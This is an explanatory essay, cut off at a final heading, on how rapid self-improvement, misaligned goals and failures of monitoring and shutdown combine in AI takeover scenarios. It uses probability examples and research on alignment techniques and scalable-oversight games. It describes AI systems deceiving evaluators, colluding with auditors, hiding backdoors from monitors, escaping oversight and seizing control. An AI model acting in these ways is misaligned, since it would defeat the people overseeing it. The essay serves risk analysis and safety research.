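# How the assumptions in AI takeover scenarios depend on one another: rapid self-improvement, misaligned goals, and failures of monitoring and shutdown

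## What does an AI takeover scenario assume?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human institutions and humans cannot regain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised worries of this kind in the early decades of computing. Current policy documents usually use the broader term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review of the evidence on AI risks, applies that term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A takeover is the case in which it is impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous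 behaviour first.

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes one such scenario. A company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, using human feedback on many kinds of task, until Alex can do scientific research by itself. The human evaluators make mistakes and sometimes reward work that only looks good, so training favours a model that always appears safe and deceives people when that earns more reward. Magma then deploys many copies, which produce decades' worth of innovation in months. Staff lose track of what the copies are doing, and the copies eventually seize control and defend it against anyone who tries to take it back. Cotra does not present this as a forecast. She expects slower progress, with more division of labour between models, and assumes a reckless Magma to work out what would happen if nobody took more than basic precautions.

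Three claims do most of the work in stories like this one:

- R, rapid self-improvement: AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that capability rises much faster than under human researchers, over weeks or months and not years.
- M, misaligned goals: the AI systems pursue goals that differ from those their developers intended.
- F, failure to notice or stop: the developers do not find out what is happening, or do not stop it, in time.

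### Rapid self-improvement (R)

Good wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". One AI system builds a second, which builds a third, and so on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes both an AI system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can also run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers. Rapid self-improvement therefore does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

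*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In the mechanism it describes, better AI systems provide a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas factories take longer to produce better chips.

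R is true if this loop speeds up enough to meet that bar. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could prevent it:

- Ideas become harder to find, so each further gain takes more research than the last.
- Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and the supply of either may grow too slowly.
- Some research tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
- Some steps simply take time, above all training runs, which can last three months or more however able the researchers are.

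Fully automating AI research would not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a series of models that automation can occur without such acceleration if diminishing returns or a bottleneck are strong enough. Partial automation is even weaker evidence of acceleration. Anthropic reports that AI systems accounted for more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, yet Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. They think newer systems are probably approaching it.

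### Fast progress, discontinuous progress and the number of systems

R is a claim about the speed of progress and leaves open whether that progress is smooth. Suppose that some measure of AI ability takes twelve months to double, then six months, then three, then six weeks. Progress becomes extremely fast, and if the pattern continued, every later doubling would happen within two years of the start. But the curve has no break, and someone who plotted it could predict the next doubling. Progress is discontinuous if a system suddenly appears far above the earlier trend, say by five doublings.

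Writers on the subject call the transition to vastly superhuman AI a "takeoff", but they define its speed differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as AI Impacts summarises him, called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so most people would find even Christiano's "slow" takeoff frantic. R, which specifies weeks or months, can be true in a takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate and Christiano slow.

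*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, an online table of the positions in this debate, supports that. It lists an intelligence explosion for both Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of sudden takeoff, but a discontinuity only for Yudkowsky. The two are also closer than their labels suggest. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Economic output is an imperfect guide to how AI is progressing. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years but have little effect on the wider economy until it was almost transformative. Output figures would then jump without a jump in the technology.

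Scenarios also differ in whether one system or project gets far ahead of everyone else (unipolar) or many systems of comparable ability share the field (multipolar). Smooth progress need not keep rivals close together. In a scenario that the same table attributes to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, there is an intelligence explosion without a discontinuity, and a single project still gets massively ahead. A small lead can grow into a large one if the leader's AI systems are also its researchers.

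### Misaligned goals (M)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways a model can acquire goals nobody wanted. In goal misspecification, people give the system a goal that poorly represents the one they had in mind. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the systems were not correct more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

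Takeover scenarios need a stronger form of M than the misplaced coin or the flattering answer shows. The system must keep its goal over time, plan for it, and be better able to achieve it with humans out of the way. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail and expose a user, which nobody had intended, but a system can produce a threat without having a plan. The usual argument that humans would be in the way is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. AI systems with the wrong goals might therefore, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it, "prefer a world where they are fully in control".

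M is false if the system robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call developer-alignment. The dangerous form of M is also false if the system has no lasting goals. Humans could lose control even if M stays false. A developer might deliberately build a system to escape control, or the system might break down for reasons unrelated to misalignment, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, call a pure malfunction.

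The direct evidence on M is thin so far. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that matter for loss of control. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for goal misgeneralisation, strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score its work. That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The most common weakness was that results from artificial settings may not carry over to real use. The studies also cover only models available up to mid-2025, so their findings may be out of date.

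### Failure to notice or stop (F)

In Uuk and colleagues' account, developer-alignment is enough for control but not necessary, because sufficient safety measures might contain a misaligned system. F therefore has to be a separate assumption. It has two parts with different causes. In F1, the developers do not find out about the problem while they could still act. In F2, they find out but fail to stop the system.

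F is false only if the developers both notice the problem in time and stop the system. As an invented example, if they had a 90% chance of noticing in time and a 90% chance of stopping the system once they had noticed, they would prevent the disaster 81% of the time, and F would have a probability of 19%.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a checklist from safety engineering that sorts the causes of these failures well. The checklist treats oversight as a loop in which a controller receives feedback about a process and sends commands back to it. Late, incorrect or corrupted feedback causes monitoring failures (F1), such as when the model recognises a test, nobody reads the logs, or the work is too difficult for reviewers to judge. The remaining faults cause shutdown failures (F2). The people in charge may have accurate information but make the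 wrong decision, perhaps because a launch is due. They may give the right order, but it never takes effect because someone has left a credential active. Or the order may arrive but change nothing because copies of the system are already running on other machines.

"In time" also needs a deadline, which for a takeover is the last moment at which people could still recover. If developers discover a misaligned system late but shut it down before that point, even at great expense, F is false. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Plans to contain the system, neutralise the threat and recover apply to the first kind, while the second can only be prevented. Official definitions differ on whether loss of control must be irreversible. Stix and colleagues found that the European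 Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, while other definitions include the absence of any clear way to regain control.

### Seven scenarios compared

Not every takeover scenario contains all three assumptions in the same form, and several do not assume R. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven scenarios that were prominent at the time. They defined a takeover as any outcome in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. They sorted the scenarios by whether capability jumps suddenly, how many systems take over, and the kind of alignment failure. A failure is "outer" if the system adopts a training objective that rewards the wrong thing, and "inner" if the system ends up with a goal other than the one it was trained on. The last column below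 applies the definition of R to their descriptions.

| Scenario | Sudden jump in capability? | Systems that take over | Alignment failure | Rapid self-improvement (R)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Outer or inner, in two versions | Yes |
| Flash economy | Yes | Several | Outer | Not specified |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many | Outer | No |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many | Outer | Not required, though progress accelerates |
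| Production web | No | Many | Outer | No |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many | Inner | No |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | No | One | Outer or inner | Yes |

In the classic "brain in a box" scenario, familiar from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one AI system rapidly becomes superhuman at everything in a world otherwise much like today's, and nobody can undo the result of its intelligence explosion. The "soft takeoff" scenario ends similarly but develops more gradually. Many AI systems are already at work across the economy when one invests more than its rivals in improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition.

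Christiano's *What failure looks like* has neither a jump in capabilities nor an intelligence explosion. In its first part, AI systems run more and more of society in pursuit of measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, and humans gradually lose influence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would still call this loss of control, since its definition includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. In the second part, AI systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, gives them a chance to take over. Clarke and Martin place the point of no return in that story before any intelligence explosion. They cite a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers how likely different scenarios were, supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe.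 The average answers were 16% for the superintelligence scenario and 34% for the two parts of *What failure looks like* together. The survey is from 2021, before AI systems wrote most of the code at AI companies, but it shows that researchers were also worried about scenarios without rapid self-improvement.

The scenarios also differ in how they explain the failure of monitoring and shutdown (F). If a system becomes superhuman within days, its developers have little chance to correct anything. In the gradual stories, people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often despite warning signs, meaning visible failures short of catastrophe. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent earnings, and people respond with better sensors and adjusted rewards, which work for a while. A gradual story therefore needs a reason why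 nobody stops the deployment. The usual reasons are profit, military rivalry, weak regulation and uncertainty about whether anything is seriously wrong.

More recent stories, such as *AI 2027* and the tale of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have brought the combination of all three assumptions to a much larger public. The economist Robin Hanson objects that such scenarios combine several unlikely claims. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes six conditions that must all hold for a fast takeoff to end in catastrophe, and concludes that disagreements are about which condition is implausible. This is a reasonable way to find out where two people differ, but it examines the conditions one at a time. Uuk and colleagues say that safety measures might contain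 a misaligned system, but they add in a footnote that whether the measures are sufficient depends partly on how capable the system is. Should someone who comes to accept R therefore also change the odds they give to M, F1 and F2?

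## How does dependence between assumptions change the probability of the whole scenario?

Hanson argues that a takeover by a self-improving AI needs too many unusual things to happen together. He makes the case in an essay for the magazine Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). His target is a scenario that people in this debate call "foom", in which one AI system explodes in power from almost nothing until it outmatches the rest of the world. By his account, the scenario assumes that:

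- an AI system that is trying to improve itself finds a way to do so far faster than any earlier method;
- the method works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude of improvement;
- a single project keeps this powerful technology to itself for a long time;
- the system becomes an agent that acts on its own goals, and is no longer a tool under other people's control;
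- its goals change radically as it grows;
- its owners, who test and monitor it heavily, do not notice the change.

Hanson compares these claims with the history of technology and finds little precedent for them. Most innovation has come in small steps. Even the industrial revolution was fast without being "lumpy", his word for progress that arrives in a few big jumps. Few technologies improve abilities across the board, and one project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long. A technology with all these properties would be rarer still. He also doubts that capable AI systems naturally turn into agents, or that their values typically change radically as they grow. He says that companies and their customers roughly choose the values that AI systems act on and bear most of the losses from mistakes, so they have good reason to keep testing, which costs little. He gives the whole scenario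 a probability of "much less than one percent".

The first three items on the list are a demanding version of R, the next two concern M, and the last is F1, the failure to notice. M does not require the system's goals to change as it improves, because the system could have the wrong goals before it starts.

Hanson's essay gives no figures for the separate assumptions, so readers can't tell how far he allowed for links between them. We can learn more from his reasoning about monitoring in an earlier blog post. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), Liron Shapira's reply to that post, quotes the relevant passages. Hanson expects the transition to an economy dominated by AI to last roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. That is a good reason to think F improbable if the change takes a decade, but the scenario assumes R, under which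 it takes weeks or months. In Hanson's description of the foom scenario in the same post, testing and monitoring fail because the explosion happens "too fast", or because the system hid its intentions beforehand. Estimating the probability of the whole scenario therefore requires the probability of F given R.

### The chain rule

The conditional probability of F given R is the probability that F is true on the supposition that R is true. The probability of all three assumptions together follows from the chain rule:

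P(R, M, F) = P(R) × P(M given R) × P(F given R and M)

Rapid self-improvement (R), misaligned goals (M), and failures of monitoring and shutdown (F) can each be given a separate probability. Multiplying these, P(R) × P(M) × P(F), gives the probability of the whole scenario if the three assumptions are independent, meaning that the truth of any of them would not change the probability of the others. If they are not independent, the product can be badly wrong.

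Suppose a forecaster gives R a probability of 0.2. She gives M a probability of 0.6 if R is true and 0.3 if R is false, and F a probability of 0.7 if R is true and 0.1 if R is false. F means that the developers' monitoring and shutdown would fail against a misaligned system, so it can be true even if no system is misaligned. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that M and F are independent given whether R is true.

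| | If R is true | If R is false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Misaligned goals (M) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Failure to notice or stop (F) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Both M and F | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.108 |

The overall figures are weighted averages. For M, the average is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the same calculation for F gives 0.22.

By the chain rule, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084, or 8.4%. The shortcut gives 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.22, or about 0.016, which is five times too low even though all three numbers match the forecaster's beliefs. The error arises because her 0.22 for F mostly reflects futures outside the scenario, in which R is false and developers have plenty of time.

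If she becomes convinced of R, her probability for M should rise from 0.36 to 0.6, and her probability for F from 0.22 to 0.7. Her probability for M and F together should rise from about 0.11 to 0.42. The 0.7 follows from giving the developers a 50% chance of noticing in time and, if they do, a 60% chance of stopping the system.

These conclusions depend on the conditional probabilities, each of which must be justified separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest. One step can also raise the probability of the next without making it likely. If R doubled the probability of M from 1% to 2%, the two would be strongly dependent, but M would still be improbable.

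Dependence can also make the scenario less likely than the shortcut implies. Hanson notes in the Quillette essay that people monitor more closely when circumstances change rapidly. Suppose this effect made the probability of F 0.1 if R is true and 0.25 if R is false. The overall probability of F would still be 0.22, so the shortcut would still give 0.016, but the probability of the whole scenario would now be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.012. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the separate probabilities of R, M and F and still differ by a factor of seven on the whole scenario. Those three probabilities are compatible with any answer from 0 to 0.2.

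### The least probable assumption sets a ceiling

The range has that upper end because a scenario that requires several conditions cannot be more probable than any one of them. Every future in which R, M and F are all true is also a future in which R is true, so the probability of all three cannot exceed that of R. The same is true of M and F. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk model conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions to hold together. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, for example, uses six conditions.

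Someone who thinks R very unlikely can therefore accept every link in the argument and still reject the scenario. If P(R) in the example is 0.01 and everything else in the two middle columns is unchanged, the chain rule gives 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.0042, or less than half of 1%. The shortcut gives about 0.0003, which is too low by a factor of thirteen, a larger relative error than before. Correcting this error still leaves the scenario very unlikely. Even if R made both M and F certain, the probability would be 1%.

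| | P(R) = 0.2 | P(R) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, assuming independence | 0.016 | 0.0003 |
| Chain rule | 0.084 | 0.0042 |
| Ceiling | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| M and F without R | 0.024 | 0.030 |

This is roughly Hanson's position. After their debate in July 2024, Shapira put Hanson's probability of doom at under 1% and his own at around 50% (*Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*). Much of their disagreement is about R itself, and knowing how R and F are linked would not settle that part. In exchanges reproduced in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson argues that small parts of the world find it hard to grow much faster than the whole for long, because they grow by trading with the rest. Shapira replies that apes did not share in human growth, and that horses stopped sharing in it once humans no longer needed them for transport.

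The ceiling applies to M and F too, so a forecaster's estimates must be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives R a probability of 20% and M an overall probability of 2%. The probability of M given R can then be at most 10%, because R and M together cannot be more probable than M alone. If an argument persuades this person that the probability of M given R is 60%, they must raise their overall probability for M to at least 12%.

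The ceiling that R places on the probability of the whole scenario is of limited use to a sceptic, because it depends on how narrowly R is defined. Hanson's estimate of "much less than one percent" is for a narrow version, which requires a sudden jump, inside one project, by a method that nobody else has. R itself requires none of these things, so it must be at least as probable as his version, and may be much more so. Hanson himself thinks that within the next few centuries, after a decade-long transition, the world economy may double every few months or faster, with AI as the most likely cause.

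The ceiling also applies only to the scenario that contains all three assumptions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. Real risks usually combine conjunctive and disjunctive structures. The forum entry gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds by itself. Takeover also has a mixed structure, because the gradual scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like* do not need R. In the example with P(R) at 0.01, futures with M and F but without R have a probability of 0.99 × 0.03, or about 3%, which is seven times the probability of the full scenario. Being almost certain that R is false is therefore a reason to discount the full scenario, but not the more probable route without R.

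### Links in the world and errors in the forecast

The numbers in the example do not show why F is more probable given R. There are two quite different possible reasons.

One source of dependence is that rapid self-improvement (R) causes failures of monitoring and shutdown (F). If AI systems do months of research in a few days, people have less time to read the logs and decide what to do, so they miss more problems. This causal link would exist even if nobody had made a forecast.

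The same mistake may also affect several of a forecaster's estimates, which links them even if nothing connects the assumptions in the world. Hanson judges each of his assumptions by comparison with earlier technologies and organisations. If those are a poor guide to AI, his estimates for sudden progress, agency and monitoring may all be too low.

In a second invented example, a forecaster is 80% confident that the history of technology is a good guide to AI. She gives R, M and F a probability of 5% each if it is, and 50% each if it is not. In both cases she treats the three as independent. Her overall probability for each assumption is then 14%, and multiplying the three gives about 0.3%. But the probability she should give the conjunction is 0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.5³, or about 2.5%, which is nine times higher. R has no causal effect on M or F in this example. Nearly all of the 2.5% comes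 from the possibility that the history of technology is a poor guide to AI.

Shapira's reply to Hanson challenges the use of historical trends as a guide. He imagines that someone accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York, and asks whether humanity would die out. He argues that people would answer by working out what the explosion does, not by objecting that such a sudden effect on the economy breaks with historical trends. Shapira complains that Hanson offers no rule for when to rely on trends, and suspects that people can tell only after they have studied the mechanism. Hanson replies in the comments that Shapira has no other basis for estimating rates and appeals only to uncertainty. He writes that it is hard to take seriously an argument that uses mere logical possibility to combine several unlikely assumptions.

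Both have a point. Doubt about the guide does raise the probability of the conjunction, and anyone who multiplies low estimates from a single source should allow for it. But the size of the correction depends on what the forecaster would believe without the guide. The result in the example depends mostly on the 50% figure, which is invented. If she replaced it with 10%, the conjunction would come to about 0.03%. Shapira's side can make the same kind of error. If a pessimist bases all their high estimates on one theory about how far intelligence can outrun human control, a flaw in that theory would lower them all.

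If R causes F, slowing AI research would give developers more time and make F less likely. If R and F are linked only by a shared error in the forecast, a slowdown would not improve monitoring. Evidence for R should still change the forecast, because it would suggest that the old guide it relied on was wrong about AI, and perhaps about M and F as well.

A cause must also come before its effect. Hanson points out in the same comments that a single system becomes vastly more intelligent than its rivals only after it has grown explosively, so its superior intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control the early growth. This objection is sound, and anyone defending a high P(F given R) has to show that something already present in the early stages, such as the speed of change, makes monitoring fail.

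One commenter replied to Hanson that no superintelligence was necessary. The commenter argued that companies in 2023 had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities and no mechanism to halt a training run automatically when a model became dangerous, and that managers who were warned might carry on anyway. If this is right, F is a concern at any speed of progress, and its probability rises in both middle columns of the first table. That makes the scenario more likely but doesn't show that R and F are linked.

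### Common-cause failure

Two events can also be linked in the world because they share a cause, even if neither causes the other. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event disables several components that were meant to back each other up. A flood, a design error or a badly trained maintenance crew can all do this. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disabled nearly all of its emergency diesel generators.

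Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and needs only one, and each pump fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in ten thousand. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that always disables both. Engineers call this fraction beta. The shared cause alone disables both pumps one time in a thousand, and independent failures bring the total risk to about eleven times the first estimate. With a beta of only 10%, adding the second pump cuts the risk of losing all cooling about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. A third pump of the same kind would help very little, because the shared cause would disable it too.

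In the forecaster's first example, R is a common cause of M and F. Until she knows whether R is true, learning that M is true would make R more likely and so raise her probability for F from 22% to 30%. Once she knows, M and F are independent. But M and F could have other common causes. For example, a company that rushes a product to market may train the model carelessly and also cut back on monitoring, whether or not R is true. M and F would then be dependent even after R is settled, and the probability of the scenario would be higher than 8.4%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises a similar concern about society as a whole. If essential institutions come to rely on the same AI models or infrastructure, they may fail at the same time.

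### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Many AI companies hope to make up for unreliable safeguards by combining several of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether this could work for alignment techniques, which are methods of training or designing an AI system not to cause harm. It uses the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it and disaster happens when the holes line up. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time and were independent, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, the chance of disaster would be 10%, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

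The paper covers seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI system gives the ratings, following written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge;
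- representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

Dung and Mai then asked which of these techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. They reasoned from the literature and ran no experiments. The results in their summary table come to this:

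| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
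| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| The model generalises from its training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. A developer who combined all three would therefore have three layers of protection that share most of their weaknesses. These three techniques also fit most easily into the way companies already train models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have far fewer weaknesses but cost more, and Dung and Mai doubt that leading companies would accept the extra cost while they fear falling behind their rivals.

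The row on capability matters most for the link between R and M. Four of the seven techniques in that row might fail, so rapid self-improvement could weaken several defences against misaligned goals at once. The row combines two problems, though. RLHF fails when a model's work is too advanced for people to judge, however slowly the model got there, and debate has a similar limit because it needs a human judge. R would make models reach that point sooner. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to large jumps in capability, which can leave the supervising system far weaker than the one it supervises. If self-improvement were fast but smooth, each generation might still be close enough to the last for supervision to work. The table therefore supports a link between R and M but doesn't show how strong it is.

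The entries should not be read as correlations, because two techniques can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. Nobody has measured how often any of them would fail in a highly capable system. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. In their text, Dung and Mai count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, which the table leaves unclear, and say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although the table lists it as prone to neither. They deliberately leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so their results cover defences against M but do not show whether those would fail together with defences against F.

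Because a common cause can defeat several safeguards at once, they advise that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same way as the others. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, but always on the same occasions, leaves the risk at 10%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, would cut the risk to 3%.

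## Why would rapid self-improvement make monitoring more likely to fail?

A link between R and F1, the failure to notice, meets Hanson's objection about timing only if its cause operates while the growth is still going on. Of the five main candidates for that cause, some depend on how fast AI systems improve and others on how capable they become. The difference matters because monitoring that fails at a certain level of capability would also fail there if improvement were slow, unless people used the extra time to build better monitors.

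### Less time between the first sign and the danger

Noticing and responding to a problem takes time even if the AI system does nothing to hide it. Someone has to see an odd pattern in the logs, rule out harmless explanations, convince colleagues and agree with them on a response. Suppose this takes eight weeks. If the capability of the company's systems doubles every 16 weeks, it grows 1.4-fold in that time. If it doubles every two weeks, it grows 16-fold, and the developers end up running a very different system from the one they investigated.

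Whether developers respond in time depends on how early the first warning sign comes and how fast capability grows. Suppose their response takes eight weeks, and the sign comes when the systems have an eighth of the capability that a takeover would require, so capability must double three more times. If each doubling takes 16 weeks, the developers have 48 weeks and finish with 40 to spare. If each takes two weeks, they have six weeks and finish two weeks late, even with the same staff, procedures and warning.

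Christiano thinks AI systems that do AI research could produce ten years of progress in one, according to a summary of a podcast interview in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessment is mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a similar worry. In a September 2026 essay, he described a future in which AI's growing role in improving AI leaves less time for human supervision, according to *We can't control AI if we can't control where it gets its information from*, an opinion piece in TechRadar. Both men know the companies from the inside, but they are describing what they expect, not what anyone has measured.

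The eight weeks could also shrink. OpenAI's automated monitors can flag some breaches within minutes, and a company that expects rapid progress can plan its responses in advance. These measures help most when the sign of a problem is unmistakable, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed test environment. They help less when the sign is subtle, such as a model tending to do slightly worse work on safety research than on other research, because no single case would prove anything and people might need weeks to collect enough of them. A misaligned system that planned ahead would have reason to cause subtle problems.

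### A wider capability gap

Human reviewers do not get faster or more capable as AI systems do. The TechRadar piece describes an AI system that scans thousands of pages while the person who must approve its work reads a summary and follows a few links. As the gap between what AI systems produce and what people can check grows, approval may become a formality. Many researchers hope to close this gap with "scalable oversight", in which weaker AI systems help supervise stronger ones.

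In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the gap matters. They had language models play games in which one side, the "Houdini", tries to defeat oversight and the other, the "Guard", tries to prevent that. They matched models of different strengths and gave each an Elo rating in both roles. Elo is the rating system of competitive chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. For general ability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

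There were four games:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them (the Houdini).
- In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question over three rounds, and a third model, the Guard, judges who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program. The program must still pass its ordinary tests but give a wrong result on an input that the Houdini has chosen. The Guard inspects the code.
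- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

Engels and colleagues then used the results to estimate how well "nested" oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted monitor for the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. The last column below gives their estimate of that chance when the final system is 400 points above the first monitor in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

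| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

Using more, smaller steps can help a great deal if the game favours the Guard at equal ability. Suppose a Guard has an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and the Guard has to oversee a system 800 points more able than itself. With one step, the two are evenly matched and the Guard wins half the time. The formula that Engels and colleagues use gives a success rate of 83% with two steps and 88% with five, which is the best number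 of steps in this case. If the game favours the Houdini at equal ability, a single step is best because extra steps only add chances to fail.

Speed matters because, at each step, developers must check a model well enough to trust it as the next monitor. If a check takes eight weeks, five steps take 40 weeks. If AI systems cover the whole 800 points in ten weeks, the developers have time for only one check, and their chance of success falls from 88% to 50%, even though the final system is equally capable.

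Engels and colleagues also give a formula for how long control lasts if people have to repeat such oversight indefinitely. If each round has a 1% chance of failing permanently, the chance that people still have control falls to half after 69 rounds. That takes about 21 years with a round every 16 weeks, but under three years with a round every two weeks. If each round covers the same amount of progress, the AI systems are equally capable after 69 rounds in both cases, so the faster schedule only brings the same risk sooner. Speed makes failure more likely at a given level of capability only if it also makes the rounds less reliable, for instance because developers skip steps.

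The games show that a wider gap can defeat a monitor and that the size of the effect varies a lot between tasks, but they cannot measure how likely a real developer is to miss a real problem. The Houdinis were instructed to play an adversary, and escaping in a game is much easier than escaping in reality. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. More capable Houdinis were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working flaw from the Guard. Even the strongest beat the weakest Guards barely more than half the time, which suggests that the 10% for Backdoor Code comes from extending the fitted lines well beyond the models that played. Real monitors can do things these Guards could not, such as looking inside the model or comparing thousands of its actions. But a real misaligned system could wait for a good moment, whereas a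 Houdini had to act in every game.

### Tests that describe an earlier system

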